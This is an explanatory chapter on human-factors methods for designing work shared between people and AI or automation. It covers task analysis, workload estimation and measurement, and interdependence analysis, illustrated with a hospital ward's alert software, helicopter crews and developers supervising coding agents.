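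Novices tend to go up one side and down the other. Experts take shortcuts, as when a nurse sees a patient's grey face and reaches for the phone. A machine's advice creates shortcuts too, and the ladder shows which steps they bypass:

| Step | The nurse's question | Advice that enters here | What the nurse may skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | What are the readings? | The latest readings on one screen | Looking them up |
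| Identify | What state is the patient in? | A risk score | Working out the state from the readings |
| Evaluate | What does this mean for this patient and the other seven? | A ranking of who needs attention first | Weighing one patient against another |
| Choose a task | What should happen now? | A prompt to call the doctor | Deciding whether the call is justified |
| Plan the steps | How should it happen? | A script for the call | Choosing what the doctor needs to hear |

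The ward's score enters at the "identify" step. It saves the nurse from interpreting four sets of figures, but a nurse who accepts it also accepts any errors in the readings. To check the score, the nurse has to go back only one step, to the readings. If the software instead prompted the nurse to call the doctor, checking that advice would mean going back three steps, which a nurse with seven other patients might not do. Designers who want people to check advice can introduce it at an earlier step or display the steps it skips.

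The ladder overlaps with the four stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed, which run from acquiring information to acting. Its main addition is the shortcuts, which matter when interpreting the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. In nearly all of those experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, but a nurse can make a "final decision" either by weighing up eight patients or by approving a script.

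### What the breakdown shows about dependence

After listing the operations, the analyst can ask what information each one needs from someone else, by when, and who has the authority to carry it out. An analysis of a supermarket checkout reprinted by Annett includes the operation "refer to supervisor". Beside it, the analyst noted that supervisors are not always at their desks and that the shop should review how cashiers contact them. The ward has the same problem with operation 3.1, reaching the doctor.

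A single box in a task analysis can contain many such dependences when the task is done by a team. When a warship's sonar detects a possible submarine, the crew must rule out a rock, a wreck or a pipeline. In the analysis by Annett and two colleagues, the sonar operator tells the sonar director, who confers with the warfare officer, who calls for a check of the chart. The officer of the watch plots the position, the radar and electronic warfare teams look for a return on the same bearing, others look by eye, and all of them report back. A designer who automated the chart check by comparing the sonar contact with a digital map would replace the plotting, but might lose the independent checks by radar and by eye.

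Timing can determine whether an operation is possible. HPOG's *Task analysis*, a briefing note from an oil and gas industry group, describes a plant whose backup cooling depended on operators connecting a standby pump. They had two hours to do this before they would have to release the vessel's contents. The company used hierarchical task analysis to find out where operators might make mistakes, whether they could finish in time and whether a better equipment layout would help. It wanted a fully automated system but could not install one for several months. Function allocation methods rarely mention cases like this, where people do a task until a machine can be installed to do it.

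Task analysis can show where a machine lacks the authority to continue and must hand over to a person. Wingren and colleagues were developing a robot to advise pharmacy customers on emergency contraception. Privacy made it hard to film real customers, so they recorded two pharmacists each serving three people acting as customers. They turned the recordings into a hierarchy of goals, with corrections from a pharmacist on the team, and used it to identify the points where a human pharmacist must take over. Each goal also became a state in the robot's program, so the analysis led almost directly to code.

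The number of steps two roles share is a poor guide to how much they depend on each other. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* breaks down an operation in which surgeons inject cement into the spine. Surgeons had 21 sub-steps and nurses had 20, and they shared 18 of these. Anaesthetists had 22 and shared only five with either role. But the anaesthetist monitors the patient's vital signs while the surgeon works towards the injection, and presumably needs to know what the surgeon is about to do. Roles that share few steps may therefore need to communicate more than roles that share many.

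For operation 3.2 on the ward, the analyst would write that the doctor needs the changed readings, how old they are and the patient's normal state before choosing a treatment, and that only the doctor can prescribe. Such entries feed into the interdependence table, which shows who relies on whom.

### What it misses, and how far analysts can be trusted

Plans become clumsy when several parties act at once and each one's next step depends on what the others have just done. Wingren and colleagues consider this a general limit of the method, and think it would matter even more when modelling a robot that combines several AI models. They know of notations that handle interaction better, but none that led as easily from analysis to a working program.

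A second weakness appears when nothing triggers the task. If the ward's software stops at two in the morning, no alert arrives, so the goal "respond to an alert" never becomes active and the hierarchy gives no further guidance. The domain map did lead to the printed scoring chart, but it had no sequence and couldn't have shown that the nurse must keep watching the patient while talking to the doctor. A team that expects its machine to fail sometimes will therefore want both. In 2010, Salmon and colleagues compared the theory and methods of hierarchical task analysis and cognitive work analysis, and their contributions to system design. In Naikar and Elix's terms, a task hierarchy usually describes how people do the work or prescribes how they should, whereas the domain map leaves open how they could.

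Critics also complain that the method describes tasks without offering solutions. AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls it primarily descriptive and says it rarely leads directly to a design. Usability BoK, an online reference for designers, adds that it covers existing tasks and can't predict. Annett would reject the first criticism, since he defines analysis as finding the sources of failure and proposing remedies. He also thinks designers of a new system can start from a comparable old one. The disagreement is probably about how teams use the method in practice, since drawing the diagram takes so long that many may stop there, with only a description.

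Two analysts can also draw different diagrams of the same task. Wingren and colleagues ask why hammering a nail should have two sub-goals and not three, and how level with the surface a nail must be to count as flush. Annett argues that reliability and validity are roughly proportional to the effort an analyst puts into the procedure. That is plausible, but it makes a hurried analysis hard for outsiders to judge. When interviews are coded, McDermott and colleagues think that formal checks of agreement usually take too much time for a development project, unless coders interpret the themes very differently. They suggest that coders work through one interview together before dividing the interviews between them.

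Few researchers have studied how people learn task analysis, so a hospital can't easily find out how long its staff would need to learn it. Annett notes that a strictly specified procedure is easier to learn than a craft, but someone may apply it without thinking and misread the task. The time needed for the analysis itself varies widely. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* allows three to six months for the cognitive task analysis of one operation, typically with more than 15 experts. A standard for assessing surgeons may justify that much work, but a ward deciding how its phone should display alerts would do better with a few interviews and an hour spent checking the task hierarchy with the night staff.

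### Language models as analysts

Interviewing, transcribing and sorting take most of the effort, so researchers have tried giving this work to language models. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o interview people about software for a hair salon or a ski resort. The 33 interviewees, mostly computer science students, played the client after reading a description of the business. With a three-sentence prompt, the chatbot produced summaries that covered 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. With a long prompt containing interviewing guidelines, it made fewer mistakes in technique but uncovered fewer requirements. Overall, the chatbot made about as many mistakes as student interviewers with some training.

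These interviews tested the easy part of the interviewer's job, because the students had just read the facts the chatbot was trying to uncover and none of that knowledge was hard to put into words. The chatbot also ended interviews quickly when people seemed short of time, sometimes without asking who else it should talk to. This could be a problem with night-shift nurses, who are always short of time, because analysts use that question to find other people involved in the work, such as the doctor a nurse phones.

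Later systems add more structure. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes an interviewing agent that chooses its next topic from an organised store of analysts' experience instead of improvising. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) uses a model to extract people's goals from transcripts and link each goal to the words it came from. It runs the extraction ten times because the model's answers vary. The links seem more valuable than the repeated runs, since human analysts also miss requirements or add their own, and a link lets anyone check a goal against the transcript.

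Language models have done less well at drafting a whole analysis. *From Checklists to Chatbots* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, wrote scenarios about a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator and then analysed how the operators might fail. The scenarios were technically coherent, but two specialists who reviewed the analysis found that it mixed up concepts from different methods, did not adequately identify the possible human failures and left out task analysis steps that the official guidance requires. Fluent text makes such gaps easy to overlook. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents written by three models with a human expert's, and found three recurring kinds of failure even in the set that scored closest to the expert's.

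The most favourable result comes from the maths tutors, where the model worked from experts' behaviour without interviewing anyone. Cho and colleagues gave novices different guides to replying to pupils' mistakes, then scored each reply out of ten against an expert's reply to the same mistake. Novices scored 0.84 points below the experts without a guide and 0.43 below with the three steps from the expert interviews. With the steps GPT-4o inferred from the conversations, they scored level with the experts.

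The paper's title claims more than this. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors, though less on how useful a reply was (a correlation of 0.54) than on how caring it was (0.79). The inferred steps beat the experts' steps by making replies more caring, with no significant difference in usefulness. The experts' steps came from interviews with only four people. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college's tutoring website scored as well overall as the steps inferred from 320 conversations, though the inferred steps led to more useful replies.

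All the models in these tests are at least a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. Capability clearly matters, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, reproduced the main results for replies written by a model, but the experts' own steps worked better with Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024. Newer models may well avoid the confusion of methods that the nuclear specialists found.

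The difference between a tutor and a nurse would remain even with a better model. An online tutor's replies are text, so the model had the experts' whole response to each mistake. The ward's record contains the readings from bed 6 but not the silence. No model can infer a cue that nobody wrote down, so someone still has to watch the nurse at work or ask what the nurse noticed.

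## Cognitive workload analysis: estimating and measuring mental demand

A task hierarchy lists what the nurse on the example ward has to do when an alert arrives, but it doesn't show whether the nurse has the time and attention to do it. Before a system exists, analysts can only estimate mental demand, using task timings and expert ratings. Once people are using the system or a realistic simulator, analysts can measure it from what people report, how well they perform and how their bodies react. A team that treats an estimate as a measurement may automate the wrong task.

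### Time required and time available

The simplest estimate divides the time that the tasks require by the time available. Suppose the ward has moved to hourly measurement. With invented figures, one hour looks like this:

| Task | As the protocol describes it | As the analysts found it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations of eight patients | 24 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Medicines | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
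| Alerts, at four minutes each | 4 minutes (one alert) | 12 minutes (three alerts) |
| Total | 38 of 60 minutes, or 63% | 62 of 60 minutes, or 103% |

The longer observations add 16 of the 24 extra minutes, and the extra alerts add the other eight. When the ratio is above 100%, the nurse has to postpone, shorten or drop something, or get help. The ratio does not show which of these will happen.

A nurse can also be overloaded when the ratio for the whole hour is below 100%. If three alerts arrive in an hour that otherwise goes as the protocol describes, the total is 46 minutes of work, or 77%. But if all three arrive together and the hospital wants each one dealt with within ten minutes, the nurse has 12 minutes of work to do in ten, which is 120%. Analysts therefore place the tasks on a timeline and calculate the ratio for short windows as well as for the whole hour. The length of the window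 should depend on how long the most urgent task can wait.

However, time is a poor measure of mental effort. Working out why a patient's pulse has risen for four minutes is harder than walking for four minutes. The sum is also accurate only if the nurse does one task at a time, but a nurse can chat to a patient while a blood pressure cuff inflates. A better estimate must account for which tasks people can combine.

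### Tasks that compete for the same channel

Psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory is one such account. It holds that people have several mental resources they can use at the same time, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same one. A nurse can listen to a patient while watching a gauge because the tasks use different senses. Listening to a doctor on the phone while the patient describes a pain is much harder because both tasks use hearing. A designer can use the theory to choose the form of an alert. For example, a buzz will disturb a nurse who is reading a chart less than a flashing message would.

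Analysts apply the theory by rating each task on four channels: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (movement). They can use the ratings in the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), simulation software that the US Army Research Laboratory has used since the 1990s. The analyst enters a network of tasks, along with each task's duration, frequency, ratings and operator. The software then simulates the work event by event, with some randomness, and records each operator's load at every moment.

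*Using Modeling to Predict the Effects of Automation* (Abreu, Girton and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of this kind for a Black Hawk helicopter crew on a medical evacuation flight. At one point in the simulation, the copilot was managing fuel (7.3 points across all channels), monitoring the radios (2.6) and talking to the pilot (12.3). These add up to about 22 points, but the model recorded a load of 86. The difference presumably comes from the penalty that IMPRINT adds when simultaneous tasks compete. If so, the result depends at least as much on how the software scores competition as on what the pilots said about each task.

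Abreu and colleagues counted any load above 60 as overload. Their only source for that threshold is the specialist who trained them to use the software. They cite earlier work that checked IMPRINT models against observations, experiments and surveys, which supports the general approach but not a particular cut-off. Knisely, Joyner and Vaughn-Cooke (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis and workload classification*, mention a study that checked channel ratings against a questionnaire, but note that it used no objective measures. A threshold of 60 is therefore good enough for comparing two designs under the same assumptions, but there is no reason to expect a copilot to start failing at exactly that load. IMPRINT also leaves out fatigue, experience and learning unless the analyst finds a way to build them in, which is a serious gap when modelling the end of a night shift.

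### Automating a helicopter crew's radio work

The Army wanted to know how far automation could reduce crew workload in its future helicopters. Abreu and colleagues interviewed six pilots with between 500 and more than 2,100 flight hours, who talked through a flight step by step and rated each task. The team's model covered the flight between take-off and the final hover. They ran it 50 times and counted each moment of overload as a "spike".

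They then assigned six communication tasks to a hypothetical AI system: monitoring the radios for the pilot, monitoring them for the copilot, adjusting the volume, entering a channel, selecting a channel and sending digital messages. Because someone would have to monitor the AI system, they added a monitoring task for each task they automated.

| Crew member | Spikes without automation | Spikes with six tasks automated | Change |
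|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 622 | 274 | −56% |
| Copilot | 1,240 | 1,061 | −14% |
| Both | 1,862 | 1,335 | −28% |

Nearly all the benefit came from automating radio monitoring. When the team automated only the digital messages, or only the channel changes, the copilot had slightly more workload spikes than before, though within the margin of error. Watching the AI system do these small jobs took about as much effort as doing them.

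The 56% that Abreu and colleagues present as a reduction in the pilot's workload is a reduction in the number of moments when workload exceeded a threshold. The pilot's average workload may have fallen much less. The statistically significant difference they report between the models is weak support, because the test used more than 60,000 simulated data points and further runs would make almost any difference significant. The main uncertainty is in the inputs. The team themselves chose the workload value for monitoring the AI system, and this choice largely determines which tasks seem worth automating. The pilots' ratings of the mental demand of receiving information also varied widely, from 1 to 7.

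The task most often involved in spikes in the pilot's workload was listening to the copilot. The team did not change this task, because crews have to talk to fly safely. One pilot told them that if a cockpit is silent for more than 10 to 15 seconds, the crew is not communicating enough. A workload model can show which tasks contribute to high demand, but someone who knows the work has to judge which of them should stay.

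The flight they modelled was also easy. In *What Tasks to Automate?*, Carter, Griffith and colleagues (2021) had asked 20 Army pilots to score a simple and a complex evacuation mission on a scale up to 100. The median score was 9 for the simple mission and 76 for the complex one, and no pilot scored the simple mission above 40 or the complex one below 43. The simulation left out night flying, bad weather and picking up the patient, so it can't show how much the automation would help when crews need it most.

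### Working through a NASA-TLX score

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire, at the NASA Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

After finishing a task, the person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from success to failure, so that a high number always means more load. The person then looks at the aspects in pairs and picks the one that contributed more to the workload. Six aspects make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and the weight of each aspect is the number of times the person picked it. Here is an invented result for the ward's nurse after a bad hour:

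| Aspect | Rating | Times picked | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 360 | 15 | 1,080 |

The weighted score is 1,080 / 15 = 72. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which is 360 / 6 = 60.

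Supporters of weighting argue that people mean different things by workload, and that an aspect with little bearing on a task should not dilute the score. Critics reply that the comparisons take time and often change little. They can also remove an aspect from the score. The nurse rated frustration at 50, for example, but that rating contributes nothing to the weighted score of 72. In a 2006 review of 20 years of use, Hart reported that some studies had found the plain average more sensitive than the weighted score, some less sensitive and some about the same. The plain average is probably good enough for most design work, as long as the team uses the same version throughout.

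Researchers vary the index further. *AgentStepper* (2026) left out physical demand when testing a tool for debugging AI agents, because the participants worked at computers. Without that scale, the nurse's plain average would rise from 60 to 64. Yet people at computers do not necessarily rate physical demand at zero. In *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), a test of a tool for managing AI prompts inside a code editor, participants rated it at 20 and time pressure at only 17. The average of their six ratings was 21, which the paper describes as a light load, although the table it uses to interpret the scores labels anything from 10 to 29 "medium". Such labels mean little, and a score is useful mainly for comparing the same people doing the same work in two ways.

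*Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (2025) adds that the index may not distinguish well between sources of effort, such as a hard task and a clumsy tool. Designers need to tell these apart, so it helps to ask people what made the work hard as well as how hard it was.

*Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulated agents to forecast people's scores before anyone has tried the task. That would make the index another way to estimate workload, and analysts would need to check its forecasts against real people, as they do with IMPRINT's.

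### Spare capacity and signals from the body

People fill in a workload questionnaire after the task, so it cannot show which ten minutes of an hour were the most demanding. To track demand during the task, the experimenter can give people a small extra job, called a secondary task, and record how quickly they respond to it. If they slow down, the main job is presumably taking more of their capacity.

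In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) used this method to study 20 computer science students reading Java code. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student responded by pressing a button on the thumb. The researchers chose vibration because a light would have competed with reading, as multiple resource theory predicts. Each student read six pieces of code of about 30, 45 or 70 lines, three with access to Google's Gemini chatbot and three without. The students then answered four questions about each piece without the chatbot.

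Reaction times were 11.2% longer in the AI condition, and the difference was 12.7% while students were reading. White and colleagues excluded responses made while students were typing to the chatbot, because typing would have slowed those responses regardless of mental demand. Students understood the code equally well with AI (3.22 out of 4) and without it (3.23), though so many did well that the quiz could hardly have shown a benefit.

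On a hospital ward, a button on the thumb would be a nuisance and possibly a danger. Analysts could instead time how long a nurse takes to do a minor task that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging a routine message.

Bodily measures of workload don't require people to do an extra task. Under mental load, pupils widen, the variation between heartbeats changes, and electrodes on the scalp pick up changes in brain activity. All of these can follow workload from moment to moment, but they also respond to other things. A nurse's pupils widen when moving from a bright corridor to a dark bay, and climbing stairs raises the heart rate. The measures are easier to interpret in a simulator, where the experimenter controls the light and people sit still. Abreu and colleagues note that electrode headsets are expensive and get in the way of the work.

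### When the measures disagree

White and colleagues also gave their students the NASA-TLX after each quiz and found no significant difference in reported workload between working with AI and without it. They conclude that the students did not notice the extra effort.

That may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. The reaction times came from 8,048 button presses, while 20 students doing six tasks could complete at most 120 questionnaires, so the questionnaire was far less likely to detect a small difference. The students also filled it in after a quiz that they always took without AI, and may have been rating the quiz as much as the reading. The slower reactions may also partly reflect having two screens to look at, which is a real drawback of using a chatbot but not quite the same as thinking harder.

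In design, the choice of workload measure should depend on the decision, although researchers often treat people's own ratings as the standard for judging other measures. If the hospital wants to know whether the nurse would notice one more alert, the secondary task is the better guide because it measures spare capacity. If it wants to know whether nurses will tolerate the new system for a year, their ratings matter more. Averaging the two measures would not answer either question. When people perform as well as before but respond more slowly to the secondary task, they are probably keeping up by using spare capacity, which leaves them less for an emergency.

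### The hidden work of managing automation

*Future Vertical Lift Cognitive Workload Risk Mitigation Study* (Ernst, Militello and colleagues, 2020) extends the objection to the substitution myth to workload by listing the work that people take on when a machine takes over a task. People must keep track of what the automation is doing, check which mode it is in and whether it is working properly, and anticipate what it will do next. How hard this is depends on how observable and predictable the machine is, so a better display can reduce workload without further automation.

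Workload figures also show whether a backup would work in practice. On the domain map, the nurse can replace the ward's software by working out scores by hand, which takes eight minutes for eight patients. If the software failed in the busy hour above, the alerts would also stop, so the nurse would have 40 + 10 + 8 = 58 minutes of work, or 97% of the hour. But if the three patients who would have set off alerts really are deteriorating, they still need 12 minutes between them, which raises the total to 70 minutes, or 117%. The nurse can therefore back up the software only on nights when little is wrong with the patients.

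### Too little load

In an experiment on control-room monitoring, Knisely and colleagues found that large, sudden spikes in workload went with worse performance, while a steady, raised workload went with better performance. This suggests that giving the nurse less to do is not always better. It also gives some support to counting spikes, as Abreu and colleagues did, instead of relying on averages.

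Textbooks often draw the relationship between workload and performance as a hump, with the best performance in the middle. Carter and colleagues reproduce such a curve and attribute it to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, whose 1908 experiment gave electric shocks to mice. The idea that bored people miss things is plausible, and accidents in which operators failed to notice what an automated system was doing support it. But the curve doesn't specify the level below which workload is too low.

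If sensors took over all the ward's observations, listed work would fill 14 minutes (23%) of an hour with one alert. On such a night, the nurse's losing track of how patients are doing may be a greater danger than boredom. The nurse would no longer visit eight beds an hour, so when the alert came, the nurse would first have to find out how the patient had been.

### After control changes hands

Adaptive automation is meant to keep workload from getting too high or too low by taking over tasks when a person is busy and giving them back when the person has time. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, tested how this affects workload in three experiments with 40 people each. Participants used a NASA simulator in which one person does several cockpit-like tasks at once, and Rowan compared their results with predictions from IMPRINT.

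The first two experiments established that each of the measures could distinguish easy from demanding conditions: performance, heart rate variability, pupil size and people's running ratings of their own workload. In the third, each person worked for 20 minutes without a break, in four five-minute segments that combined low or high workload with low or high automation, so the system changed state after 5, 10 and 15 minutes.

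Rowan found that workload stayed raised for a time after a change between manual and automatic control, although the models had predicted that it would fall as soon as the automation took over. Pupil size differed significantly before and after the changes, whether Rowan compared periods of 5, 15 or 30 seconds, and people's ratings differed over 30 seconds. Rowan then rebuilt the models to include a temporary increase in workload at each change.

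The segments also differed in difficulty, so some change in pupil size was to be expected, though Rowan varied their order between participants to even this out. The participants also worked in a laboratory, on a task with no real consequences. Even so, the finding points to a problem with adaptive automation. A system that steps in when someone is overloaded adds the demands of a transition when that person is least able to handle them.

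White and colleagues similarly found that students who had just used the chatbot still reacted 6.9% more slowly than those who had not during the quiz, when it was no longer available. The cause may be different, however, because students who had read the chatbot's explanation instead of the code may have had more left to work out.

Neither experiment shows how long the effect lasts in real work, because Rowan's longest comparison covered 30 seconds and the quizzes took three minutes at most. A hospital planning for software failures should still allow more than the eight minutes the arithmetic takes, because the nurse also has to find out which patients the software had scored and which readings it had used.

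### Supervising AI agents

AI agents make this hidden work a larger part of many jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while overseeing the agent, which means approving its actions, checking its accuracy and foreseeing the consequences.

The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, reported in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight spent 14% more mental effort at work, and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These are self-reported associations. Employers may assign the most AI oversight to people whose jobs were already demanding, so the survey can't show that AI caused the strain.

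In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Agents reduced workload according to 83% of them, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. The most demanding activities were making sense of code that was not their own (59%), keeping up with changes spread over several files, sessions or agents (58%) and working without knowing whether the output was right and complete (57%).

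The two answers are compatible, because an agent can remove ten hours of typing and add three hours of difficult checking. But people seem to limit how much they check. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely. Wu and colleagues wrote their own questions and did not aim for a representative sample, so the percentages are rough. They also didn't measure time or performance, and can't show whether the developers' total workload fell.

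In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied developers who run several agents at once. The 14 they interviewed typically ran three, and sometimes missed that one had stalled or was waiting for an answer. The researchers built a tool that helps plan the work, keeps a log of each agent and shows which one needs attention. They then had 16 developers do short coding tasks with and without the tool.

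With the tool, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported less effort keeping track and less context switching. The tool made the agents more observable but hardly more directable, since the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

The developers also supervised, on average, one more agent at their busiest moment. Rowan cites the law of stretched systems, which predicts this increase. Under this law, organisations use any spare capacity to get more work out of the system. A manager who learns that new software saves the ward's nurse time each hour may add a ninth patient, and hourly observations would then take 45 minutes instead of 40.

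## Interdependence analysis: finding who relies on whom

Interdependence analysis lists what the nurse and the software in the example ward need from each other. The earlier analyses covered only the ward's work and how much of it one nurse can manage. For each activity, the design team asks who could do it and who could help, then turns the answers into requirements for the machine. The technique is the core of coactive design, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed for people who work with robots (*Coactive Design*, 2014), but it suits software just as well.

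### What a task breakdown leaves out

Suppose the hospital assigns the software to score patients and the nurse to judge whether an alerted patient is really deteriorating. Every task now has an owner, but the programmers still don't know that the nurse needs to see which reading raised the score, or needs a way to tell the software that a blood pressure cuff had slipped. Hierarchical task analysis can easily miss these needs because they come from teamwork rather than from the task itself.

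A task breakdown also tends to record only what an activity requires, but much of teamwork is optional. For example, people warn each other to watch their step, mention that they are running late, or offer to pick something up on the way. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle such opportunistic dependences. They base this on their own observations, but it is a good reason to look for optional help as well as necessary help.

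Help creates new needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog has a way to navigate, but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. On the ward, if the nurse can silence alerts, the day nurse has to know which ones are silent. A design team therefore has to revisit the analysis after each design decision.

Johnson and colleagues base the method on capacity, which covers the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources, including time and energy, that a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot that can fetch a drink lacks the capacity to do so when its battery is nearly flat, and an expert nurse with no free time lacks the capacity to assess a patient.

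Under this definition, interdependence analysis comes after the other four analyses because it uses their results. Task analysis supplies the activities and the cues behind each judgement. The domain map suggests who or what else could serve the same function, and the workflow map shows when information actually arrives. The workload profile shows whether a person who could help would have time to do it. All of this varies from night to night, so the analysts also have to state which operating conditions their answers apply to.

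### Filling in the table

The analysts list the activities in the left-hand column of a table and write the capacities each activity requires beside it. They then add a group of columns for each way of assigning the roles of performer, who does the activity, and supporter, who might help. The first column in each group is for the performer, and the others are for supporters. In the next group, the analysts swap the roles.

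They give each party a colour for each capacity. The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Has to supply what the performer lacks |
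| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

A robot that can find its way around an office by itself gets green for navigation. It gets yellow for recognising coffee mugs if it sometimes fails, orange for lifting loads over its 50-pound limit, and red for opening doors if it cannot do so.

The analysts then read the colours in pairs. An orange or red performer with an orange supporter indicates a required dependence, and a yellow performer with a yellow supporter indicates an opportunistic one. If the performer is green and the supporter is red, the performer works alone. A yellow performer with a red supporter is a warning. Nobody can make up for the performer's mistakes, so the designers will have to improve the performer or find another helper.

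The team chooses which of these relationships to support. For each, it asks who needs to see what, who needs to anticipate what, and who needs to influence whom. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one, which a person could help it judge. The person had to see the obstacle (observability), the answer had to change the robot's route (directability), and the person had to be able to count on the robot to ask before it went on (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

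Johnson and colleagues warn against maximising the three qualities, because too much information can be as harmful as too little. The aim is to provide enough to support the relationships the team has chosen. After choosing a mechanism, such as Fong's screen, designers check whether it has weakened any other relationship in the table.

None of the supporter's colours represents help that makes the result worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that such help is common when people work with AI systems better than themselves. A yellow rating for a supporter is therefore a guess about reliability that the team has to test.

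### One row of the ward's table

When the phone buzzes about bed 3, somebody has to judge whether the patient is deteriorating. This activity needs at least three capacities. The ratings below are invented and apply to a normal night:

| Required capacity | Nurse performs | Software supports | Software performs | Nurse supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain fresh readings | Green | Red | Red | Orange |
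| Spot a slow change in the night's readings | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Notice that the patient is not their usual self | Yellow | Red | Red | Orange |

The nurse is rated yellow for noticing a gradual fall in blood pressure because a nurse looking after eight patients may miss it. The software compares every reading in the record, but it is also rated yellow because readings arrive late and sometimes contain typing errors. For noticing unusual behaviour, the nurse is rated yellow because some patients are new to the ward.

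When the nurse makes the judgement, the software can help with only one capacity, and its help is optional. When the software makes it, the nurse has to supply the other two capacities for the judgement to be sound. Handing the judgement to the software would therefore not free the nurse from going to the bedside. A manager who looked only at the first assignment might not realise this.

Each assignment leads to its own requirements:

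| | Nurse judges, software helps | Software judges, nurse helps |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The phone shall show which readings raised the score and when the nurse took them. | The software shall receive fresh readings, with the time of measurement, and the nurse's view of whether the patient seems normal. The phone shall show what is still missing. |
| Predictability | The software shall update the score within one minute of receiving new readings. | The software shall ask for missing information at once, and show when it will call the doctor if none arrives. |
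| Directability | The nurse shall be able to mark a reading as wrong, and the software shall then ignore it. | The nurse shall be able to bring the call forward or cancel it. |

If the software makes the judgement, it and the nurse direct each other, because the software also tells the nurse to measure a patient. The software's time limit matters most when the nurse is busy at bed 7, because neither of them can then measure the patient. The analysts could add columns for the doctor or for a nurse on the next ward. The table does not settle which assignment the hospital should choose, because that also depends on workload, risk and authority.

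### Joint activity graphs

The table shows who could help whom, but not how the activities fit together. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the institute that led the work on coactive design, represents this with the joint activity graph. The graph breaks an activity into smaller ones, as a task hierarchy does. It also records each activity's inputs and outputs, the rule for combining the results of its smaller activities, and the links that carry one activity's output to another's input.

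These links determine the order of the work. If one activity uses another's output, it has to wait. Otherwise the two can run in parallel. The rule for combining results determines whether all of the smaller activities have to succeed or any one of them is enough. Together, order and rule give four basic combinations, with examples here from the ward:

| | All must succeed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
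| In sequence | Take fresh readings, then compare them with the patient's usual state | Phone the doctor, and if there is no answer, ask the switchboard to find one |
| In parallel | One nurse supports a patient while another changes the sheets | The nurse and the software both watch for deterioration |

The choice between "all" and "any" can matter more than the ability of either party. Suppose the nurse alone would notice 80% of deteriorating patients and the software 70%, and that they miss patients independently. If either can trigger a call to the doctor, the ward catches 1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 94% of cases. If both have to agree, it catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. But the software uses the nurse's readings, so a mistyped pulse could mislead both. Their misses would therefore not be independent, and the true figure for "any" would be lower than 94%. False alarms are also rarer when both have to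 agree.

The links between inputs and outputs also help determine whom to tell about a change. Information is relevant to an activity under way if it matches one of the activity's inputs, or an input further back in the chain. For example, a corrected blood pressure reading for bed 3 is relevant to the score, and therefore to a doctor using the score to choose a treatment, but not to whoever is answering the call bell at bed 5.

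The graph's developers tested it in a version of capture the flag, in which drones tried to seize the other team's flag, carried mines into position and knocked out enemy drones by outnumbering them. Teams of 5 to 23 machines all used the same graph. When a drone on its way to the flag was knocked out, another could detect that no other drone was attempting the task and take over. In an early version, one drone took over while still carrying a mine. It repeatedly tried and failed to grab the flag because its instructions didn't include putting the mine down first. The designers concluded that they had to plan for interruptions. The same lesson applies to a nurse who leaves a half-finished round of measurements to answer an alert.

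All the players were machines, so the games show that the graph can drive coordination between programs, but not how well people work with it.

Analysts now also use the interdependence table to trace alternative paths through the work. They start at the first activity, choose any party that could perform it, and continue this way until they reach the goal. An activity is a single point of failure if every path includes it and only one party can perform it. On the ward, obtaining fresh readings is one such activity. Bedside sensors or a second person who can take measurements would remove this point of failure, but better scoring software would not.

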